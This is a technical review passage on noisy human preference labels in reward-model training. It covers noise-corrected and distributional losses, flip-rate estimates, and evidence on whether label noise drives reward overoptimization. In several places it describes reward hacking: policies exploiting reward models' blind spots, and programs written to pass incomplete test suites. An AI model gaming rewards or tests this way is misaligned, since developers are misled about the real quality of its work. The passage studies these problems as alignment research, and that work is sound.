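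Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods on three base models and two datasets. Averaged over the six combinations, the version with symmetric thresholds scored 0.785 on RewardBench, scaling the loss scored 0.768, margins scored 0.754, and soft labels with fixed targets of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% scored 0.738. The version with symmetric thresholds was the best of the four in three of the six combinations. These results are modest evidence because single runs can differ by a few points by chance, as the noise test on the same model showed.

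The advantage is clearer when predicting how strong a preference is. On 448 test pairs, the model was within one grade of the label 72.5% of the time, compared with 49% for a reward model trained with margins whose thresholds were fitted afterwards. The comparison did not include optimizing a policy against either model.

### Corrected losses

Like CleanRM's loss for single responses, the corrected loss for pairs equals the clean loss on average. Suppose A is the correct answer and 25% of labels are flipped. The corrected loss is −0.87 when the label is right and 3.13 when it is wrong, which averages to the clean loss of 0.13.

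The price is scatter. The values for right and wrong labels differ by (r(A) − r(B))/(1 − 2ε), so the variance is

ε(1 − ε) · (r(A) − r(B))² / (1 − 2ε)²

The table applies this to the gap of 2. The last column is the number of such labels needed to reduce the standard error of the average loss to 0.1.

| Flip rate | Loss, right label | Loss, wrong label | Standard deviation | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
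| 10% | −0.12 | 2.38 | 0.75 | 56 |
| 25% | −0.87 | 3.13 | 1.73 | 300 |
| 40% | −3.87 | 6.13 | 4.90 | 2,400 |
| 45% | −8.87 | 11.13 | 9.95 | 9,900 |

The average is 0.13 in every row. At ε = 50% the formula divides by zero, since coin tosses contain nothing to recover.

There is a further problem when each pair has only one label. The loss for the losing label equals the loss for the winning label plus the gap, so the corrected loss simplifies to

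loss(A over B) − ε/(1 − 2ε) · (r(A) − r(B))

The gradient of the ordinary loss shrinks toward zero as the gap grows, but the second term's gradient stays constant. At ε = 25% its magnitude is 0.5 however far ahead A already is, so the loss can fall without limit. A network that can memorize pairs, including the flipped ones, can therefore lower this loss more than the ordinary one by doing so. The correction is safest when many similar pairs constrain the model or when training stops early.

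#### A wrong guess for the flip rate

If the true flip rate is ε but the developer assumes e, then with unlimited labels the model learns the probability

½ + (p − ½) · (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2e)

where p is the probability that mistake-free annotators prefer A. The table shows the learned gap when the true rate is 15%.

| Assumed flip rate | Gold gap of 1 | Gold gap of 2 | Gold gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
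| 0% | 0.67 | 1.19 | 1.64 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.61 | 2.47 |
| 15% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 2.83 | no limit |
| 25% | 1.54 | no limit | no limit |

Setting ε too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place. Setting it too high is worse, because the formula gives probabilities above 100% for clear pairs, and the model then widens the reward gaps on those pairs for as long as training continues. A developer can easily make this mistake by entering the annotators' disagreement rate as ε. Annotators who disagree on 25% of pairs have a flip rate of about 15%, so entering 25% would put the developer in the bottom row of the table.

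#### Flip rates that vary by pair

Xu and colleagues correct the probability inside the logarithm instead:

loss = −log( (1 − ε)·P(A beats B) + ε·P(B beats A) )

At ε = 25%, the pair with a gap of 2 has a loss of 0.37 and a push of 0.08. If the annotator had chosen B, this loss would narrow the gap with a push of only 0.17, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary loss and 1.38 for the corrected loss. The loss also never exceeds −log ε, or 1.39, so one wrong label has a limited effect on the model. But a model that is confidently wrong will barely react to the labels that contradict it.

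Their method, FA-DPO, predicts a separate flip rate ε for each pair, using a logistic regression on the pair's features. Training alternates between updating the regression and the policy. When a pair's ε passes 50%, its update to the policy reverses direction. Flip rates generally can't be inferred from noisy labels alone, so the method relies on the features to separate flips from real preferences. Xu and colleagues prove that the regression converges quickly, but only if the policy already predicts true preferences accurately.

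Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were trained directly on UltraFeedback pairs, with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. On 1,000 prompts, GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. The smoothed and corrected rows use a single ε for all pairs.

| Loss | Llama, 20% flips | Llama, 40% flips | Mistral, 20% flips | Mistral, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 62.9% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 35.4% |
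| smoothed | 64.5% | 56.1% | 47.8% | 34.6% |
| corrected | 59.8% | 55.9% | 44.8% | 36.7% |
| FA-DPO | 65.1% | 68.5% | 61.4% | 59.0% |

The smoothed and corrected losses performed about the same as the ordinary one, but this test was hard for them and favored FA-DPO. The researchers used a random logistic rule to assign each pair a flip probability based on its features, then reversed every pair with a probability of at least 80%. The flips therefore followed a pattern, such as reversing most pairs of a certain length, and FA-DPO is designed to detect patterns of exactly this form. The researchers limited FA-DPO to length features to make the match less perfect.

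FA-DPO's win rate with Llama went up when the flip rate doubled, which suggests that it had largely learned to reverse the pattern of flips. Real labeling mistakes are unlikely to be so regular. If 40% of the labels were flipped at random, no method could tell from a pair's length which ones to reverse.

Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO is another correction with a varying rate, and it mixes keeping, flipping and tying each pair. Its tie loss equals the loss of whichever label contradicts the model, so it grows with the size of the gap in either direction. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary Direct Preference Optimization, and the next-best method won 55.5%.

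### What the studies optimized

| Study | Remedy | What was optimized | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | smoothing and ensemble margins | PPO against a reward model, no KL penalty | GPT-4 |
| Chittepu and colleagues | margins from preferences over preferences | the policy directly | UltraRM and AlpacaEval 2 |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | learned thresholds | nothing | accuracy benchmarks |
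| Xu and colleagues | flip rate for each pair | the policy directly | DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o |
| Cho and colleagues | keep, flip or tie | the policy directly | language models |
| Huang and colleagues | reliability weights | the policy directly | alignment benchmarks |

Only Wang and colleagues optimized a policy against a learned reward model, and they had no gold reward to measure where quality peaked. The other policy results compare finished models. They show that some of these losses produce better answers after a fixed amount of training, but a loss that widens the spread of scores could still make quality peak earlier.

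A test in the gold-model design would again have to equalize the spread of the scores before PPO, because the losses produce different spreads. Some runs should also give the corrected loss a wrong flip rate, since developers never know the true one.

### Two equal responses or two opposed groups

These methods all give each response a single score, so a 50–50 vote produces equal scores whether everyone was indifferent or half strongly preferred one response and half the other. The true label that Huang and colleagues infer for each pair has the same limit, though they describe it as a statistical summary of conflicting judgments and don't claim that one answer is objectively correct.

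Comparisons with other responses can tell the two cases apart. Suppose a user asks for information that could be misused. Response A answers in full. Half the annotators judge helpfulness and score it 4, and the other half judge safety and score it −4. Response B is a polite refusal that everyone scores 0. Votes between A and B split evenly. Each can then be compared with response C, a partial answer that everyone scores 2, and response D, a rude refusal that everyone scores −2.

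| Opponent | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| C (score 2) | 44% | 12% |
| D (score −2) | 56% | 88% |

A's results barely depend on its opponent, because one group nearly always likes A and the other nearly always doesn't, and a single score for A can't produce this pattern.

*Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), fits a spread of scores to each response. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

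P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version outputs a probability for each of several score levels, which can represent two separate groups. Both train on ordinary preference pairs, without any record of who gave which label.

The paper also proves that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons a response wins, when the labels depend on information missing from the model's input. Borda count ignores much of how strongly people prefer one response to another. If 60% of annotators prefer A by 3 points and 40% prefer B by 8, A wins 57% of the labels and gets the higher score, even though B's average reward is 1.4 points higher.

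When a reward model gives a spread of scores for each response, the policy can be optimized cautiously by maximizing a low percentile of the scores instead of the mean. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4 for A, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for B. The mean favors A, but the tenth percentile is −4.1 for A and −1.3 for B, so a cautious reward favors B, the refusal.

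Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Scoring by a low percentile made the reward model less likely to prefer a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt (one written to get around a model's safety training), with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The test compared scores on existing responses, so it doesn't show how a policy would behave after long optimization.

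A wide spread can come from guessing as well as from disagreement about values. When annotators guess on long technical answers, they push those answers' win rates toward 50%, and the model would give those answers a wide spread too. The cause may not matter for a policy that avoids both kinds of answer, but a cautious reward would then discourage useful answers that are merely hard to judge.

The spread also reflects variation in the annotators' labels, not gaps in what the reward model has learned. A rare type of response with only a few labels, all wrong in the same direction, could get a high mean and a narrow spread, and a cautious policy would still exploit it. An ensemble is better suited to catching these errors because its members are more likely to disagree on responses with few labels.

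## Does human label noise cause overoptimization in real training runs?

It is tempting to blame ordinary human mistakes for the overoptimization that developers see. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* contains a short version of the argument: reward models memorize the wrong patterns in noisy data, and policies then exploit the resulting blind spots. Dubois and colleagues are more cautious and only hypothesize that the variability of human labels is partly responsible. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

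1. Human preference labels contain roughly 15% to 25% error.
2. The errors behave like independent flips.
3. Flips at that rate worsen overoptimization in synthetic tests.
4. Real training runs resemble those tests in model size, amount of data and optimization pressure.

Even if all four premises hold, it follows only that label noise is one cause of overoptimization in practice, not that it is a main cause, as is usually concluded. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with perfect labels, so calling noise a main cause requires comparing its effect with those of the other causes.

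### The error rate

Published agreement rates are consistent with noisy preference labels. Labellers in the summarization project agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that about 17% of labels were flipped. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of pairs. If both groups were equally fallible, the flip rate was about 24%. Anthropic vetted its crowdworkers on their writing, not on their labels. The 63% figure comes from about 320 pairs, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative.

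Reward model accuracy gives a second estimate of label noise. No model can predict random flips, so if a model correctly predicts 74% of held-out labels, at most 26% of them are random errors. Anthropic's final reward model reached 74% on responses from the starting model but only 67% on responses from policies already trained with RLHF, which raises the limit to 33%. Labels on better responses may therefore be noisier, but these responses may instead be harder for the reward model to score accurately.

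The premise gives every wrong label equal weight, but many errors fall on pairs of nearly equal quality, where choosing the worse response does little harm. When both groups in Yan and colleagues' test had a preference, they contradicted each other on only 7% of pairs. Agreement rates can also understate the problem, because they miss every mistake that annotators share. The 15% to 25% range is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many labels are wrong, but a poor measure of the harm they do.

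### Whether the errors are independent

Duan and colleagues simulate human labels by reversing a fixed share of pairs, chosen uniformly at random, which they call a standard protocol. They intend this to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory", but only noisy annotations resemble random flips. Differences of taste depend on the annotator, and some mistakes, such as preferring longer responses, recur across annotators. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, a mistake that anyone who doesn't click the links will make.

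Some evidence suggests that much of the labelling error is random. In the summarization project, a majority of three labellers agreed with the researchers more often than a single labeller did. At Anthropic, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned mainly from crowdworkers' labels. This would happen if the model averaged out the crowdworkers' random mistakes. But the model had also trained on votes from StackExchange and Reddit, which may explain some of its agreement.

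The second premise is therefore partly true. Bad labels could still cause overoptimization if consistent errors matter more than random ones, but in that case collecting more labels would not fix the problem.

### Flips in synthetic tests

The third premise has good support at a 25% flip rate, where AlpacaFarm's win rates began to fall and Coste and colleagues' mean ensemble overoptimized. The support is weaker at the rates that most agreement figures imply. AlpacaFarm showed no visible peak at 17.5% flips, though the curve may have ended too soon to show one. Another test found lower gold reward with 15% noise, but this doesn't establish worse overoptimization, because a noisy reward model could be less useful from the first step.

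### How closely real runs resemble the tests

The table compares the effective sample sizes of the synthetic tests and two projects with real labels, calculated at the error rates estimated earlier.

| Labels | Number | Error rate | Equivalent clean labels | Reward model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, simulated pool with 25% flips | 10,000 | 35% | 900 | 7B |
| Dubois and colleagues, human labels | 10,000 | 27% | 2,100 | 7B |
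| Coste and colleagues, 25% flips | 46,000 | 25% | 11,500 | 7M to 1.3B |
| Bai and colleagues, half of the dataset | 70,000 | 24% | 18,000 | 13M to 52B |
| Stiennon and colleagues, early reward model | 47,000 | 17% | 21,000 | 1.3B |

The two AlpacaFarm datasets are equivalent to about 2,000 clean labels or fewer, a range in which Gao and colleagues' reward models barely learned anything. AlpacaFarm's reward models did learn something useful, so that threshold doesn't apply to them exactly. Noise should still do the most damage in datasets this small, and the two real projects had roughly ten times as much effective data. Anthropic's largest reward model was also 40 times the size of the largest that Coste and colleagues tested.

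Real training runs, however, may apply as much optimization pressure as the experiments, or more. Best-of-12,500 sampling, the strongest that Coste and colleagues tested, corresponds to a KL distance of 8.4 nats. The policies that Stiennon and colleagues chose as final were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. Bai and colleagues set the KL penalty's weight to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Reinforcement learning uses more KL distance than best-of-n sampling for the same effect, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that real runs optimize less.

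### What 16% flips cost with 100,000 labels

Suppose a developer has 100,000 labels and 16% of them are flipped, the rate implied by 73% agreement. The effective sample size is

100,000 · (1 − 2 × 0.16)² ≈ 46,000

The flips remove as much information as discarding 54% of the labels would, so the developer would need about 216,000 labels at the same flip rate to make up for the loss.

By most measures, that loss is small at this scale. Bai and colleagues fitted the accuracy of their helpfulness reward models with

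accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, cutting D to 46% costs about 1.2 points of accuracy, and the 1.1 points per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues measured gives the same figure. If the peak gold reward grows with √(log M), as Aouad and colleagues found, it falls by about 3%, and a policy should stop about 0.8 nats earlier.

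These are averages, but optimization pushes a policy toward the particular responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 rare types of response, each in only three pairs. At 16% flips, at least two of the three labels are wrong for about 7% of the types, or about 70. If half of those types are bad, the policy could exploit about 35 overrated types, compared with none under clean labels. The example overstates the danger, since a reward model also learns about a rare type from similar responses. But it shows how a loss that hardly affects accuracy or the peak could still make the fall after the peak steeper. Whether the loss matters therefore depends on how far the developer optimizes the policy.

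### Anthropic's split-data test

Bai and colleagues tested for overoptimization using real human labels and no gold reward. They split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They optimized policies with PPO against a reward model from the first half and scored them with models from the second. In one set of runs, seven policies of different sizes all trained against a 52B reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Scores from different reward models don't share a zero point, so they subtracted each model's average score on a held-out set.

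The reward models trained on the two halves of the data gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model that the policy was trained against gave higher scores than the other, a sign of overoptimization. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

Random mistakes in one half of the labels are unrelated to those in the other, so they can contribute to this gap, though it could have other sources too.

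| Source of error in the reward models | Common to both halves? | Contributes to the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| random labelling mistakes | no | yes |
| chance differences in which pairs each half contains | no | yes |
| randomness in training | no | yes |
| biases that annotators share | yes | no |
| types of response missing from the whole dataset | yes | only if the models extrapolate differently |

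The gap is therefore a rough upper limit on the direct effect of random noise and a lower limit on overoptimization from all causes. Noise could account for much of the gap. At 63% agreement, the 70,000 labels in each half carry about as much information as 18,000 clean ones. If the error variance is inversely proportional to the equivalent number of clean labels, flipped labels account for about three quarters of the variance behind the gap. The true share is probably lower, because training randomness also adds variance and even careful annotators would disagree on close pairs.

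Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive because reward models from both halves may fail in the same way. The experiments are also limited because they capped responses at 32 tokens, which left the policy little room to exploit a preference for length. And a gap between the two reward models' scores can open while both are still rising, so it doesn't prove that quality fell.

To separate noise from the other sources, researchers would need different annotators to label the same pairs again. Reward models trained on the two sets of labels would see the same text but different random mistakes. The effect of noise would be the gap between these models minus the gap between two models trained on identical labels with different seeds. At Anthropic's scale, the relabeling would take about 70,000 more judgments.

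### Human preference against optimization strength

Stiennon and colleagues' curve is better evidence that quality falls, because people judged the optimized summaries. Their preference for these summaries rose under light optimization, then fell as optimization increased. The judges' random mistakes can't explain the fall, since such mistakes pull every result toward 50% without changing the order.

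The curve is much weaker evidence about the cause, because it comes from a single reward model with a single level of label noise. Stiennon and colleagues suggest that the causes were the model's limited capacity and the small amount of data, from a narrow range of summaries. They don't list label noise, but it made the data shortage worse, because the reward model's 47,000 labels were equivalent to only about 21,000 clean ones.

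The narrow range of policies in the comparison data looks more important than label noise. Only about 2,600 of the 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and that policy had a KL distance of just 1.8 nats from its starting point. The most optimized best-of-n policy in the data was at 3.2 nats, but the curve includes a policy with a KL distance of 250. The reward model had to score summaries unlike any that annotators had seen, and this would have been true even with perfect labels.

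Random noise alone also can't easily explain the far end of the curve, where the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with human preferences. Errors unrelated to quality weaken a positive correlation but don't reverse it, so some kinds of bad summary must have received systematically high scores.

Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern when they optimized for ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE has no label noise because it doesn't use preference labels, yet quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with any of the learned reward models. Overoptimization in a real project can thus be severe without any mislabelled pairs, though the comparison doesn't measure how much label noise contributed to overoptimization of the learned reward models.

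### Fresh responses with noisy labels

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic believed that their reward models failed at high scores because they had too little data in that range. So for about five weeks, they retrained the reward models and policies roughly weekly and had crowdworkers compare the new policies' responses.

To check that the gain didn't come from the extra data, they trained two policies with the same settings, each using a reward model trained on 44,000 comparisons. One reward model learned only from comparisons of the starting model's responses. The other learned from an even mixture of comparisons of the starting model's responses, responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, and responses from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model learned from the mixture.

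The labels in the mixture were probably no cleaner. The final reward model predicted 74% of held-out labels on the starting model's responses, 70% on the best-of-n responses, and 67% on responses from RLHF policies. The developers got a better policy by spreading the same number of labels over more kinds of response, perhaps with more noise. The experiment doesn't show how much better the policy would have been with cleaner labels.

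Based on evidence from real labels, noise probably makes overoptimization worse, but nobody has shown that it is a main cause. Gaps in the range of responses that annotators compared are a better-supported explanation.

### Who labels preference data now

Both projects date from 2022 or earlier, and recent recipes differ from them on nearly every point in the fourth premise. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), developers trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs labelled by a language model, DeepSeek-V3. The reward model had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, plus an output for the score. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a set of about 420,000 pairs, some labelled by GPT-4o and others by a program that checks answers.

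NVIDIA still uses human preferences, but with a much larger reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a *generative reward model*, which writes out an analysis of the responses before scoring them. It has 235 billion parameters and was trained on HelpSteer3, votes from users of a public chatbot arena, and synthetic safety data. The paper cites other work to argue that such models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. None of the tests with flipped labels used a generative reward model, and the effective sample size formula doesn't directly apply to one.

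Reward models also seem to change less often than Anthropic's did in 2022. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained with the preference data and reward-model recipe of Nemotron 3 Nano. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds newly collected preference data and a new variant of an earlier generative reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model with 8 billion parameters and no new labels. In recipes like these, the reward model may never have been trained on responses from the policy it scores, so poor coverage is a bigger concern than it was in Anthropic's weekly cycle.

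Developers guard against known biases; for example, the recipes in *Rufus-Air* and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* both adjust the reward for length. It is less clear that developers would notice overoptimization. The *Rufus-Air* team tracked the score on a separate set of prompts every five steps, but that score came from the reward model used in training, so it is still a proxy reward.

Synthetic tests are starting to reach a similar scale. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses one gold-standard judge both to label about 164,000 training examples and to evaluate the policies. The judges it trains have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Flipping 16% of the labels in a setup of that size would test the fourth premise much more directly than the 2023 experiments did.

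### AI labels and checkable rewards

Developers can cheaply remove much of the random noise by using language models as labellers. In the *DeepSeek-R1* recipe, DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order. The developers averaged the scores and kept only pairs whose averages differed by more than 1. Averaging reduces random error, and the cutoff removes close pairs, where mistakes are most common.

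Errors that the labeller repeats survive this process. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that a single judgment by DeepSeek-V3 was right on 87.0% of RewardBench, and a majority of six was right on 89.6%. If each vote had independently had the same 13% chance of error on every pair, six votes would have cut the error rate to about 2%. It fell only to 10.4%, so about four fifths of the errors remained. Some of these may be mistakes in the benchmark's own labels, and others may be pairs that are too hard for the model, but few behave like random flips.

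AI labellers may also state a preference where people would call a tie. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language models and a group of non-expert annotators compared a trained policy with its starting model. The language models' majority verdict favored the trained policy on 63.3% of prompts and the starting model on 13.3%. The human majority favored the trained policy on 50.7% and the starting model on 8.7%. Leaving out ties, the trained policy won 83% of comparisons with the language models as judges and 85% with people. The main difference was in ties, which the language models called on 23% of prompts and people on 41%. Labels from such models would therefore record clear preferences for many nearly equal pairs, and the reward model would learn any consistent bias that decided them.

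For some tasks, a program can replace human judgment by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, about 180,000 of the 420,000 pairs got their labels from such checks, although the 7B model didn't train on those pairs. The remaining errors are systematic. If a test suite misses a case, it accepts the same faulty program every time, and a policy can learn to write such programs.

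As tasks with checkable answers move out of preference training, the remaining preference labels become harder to call right or wrong. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as the tool for questions without a right answer, such as which of two poems is better. Labelers may often disagree on such pairs, but much of that disagreement reflects taste. Lambert notes that applications now also collect preferences from users in everyday use, for training or only for evaluation. Even a very large number of these labels would reflect users' widespread liking for agreeable answers.
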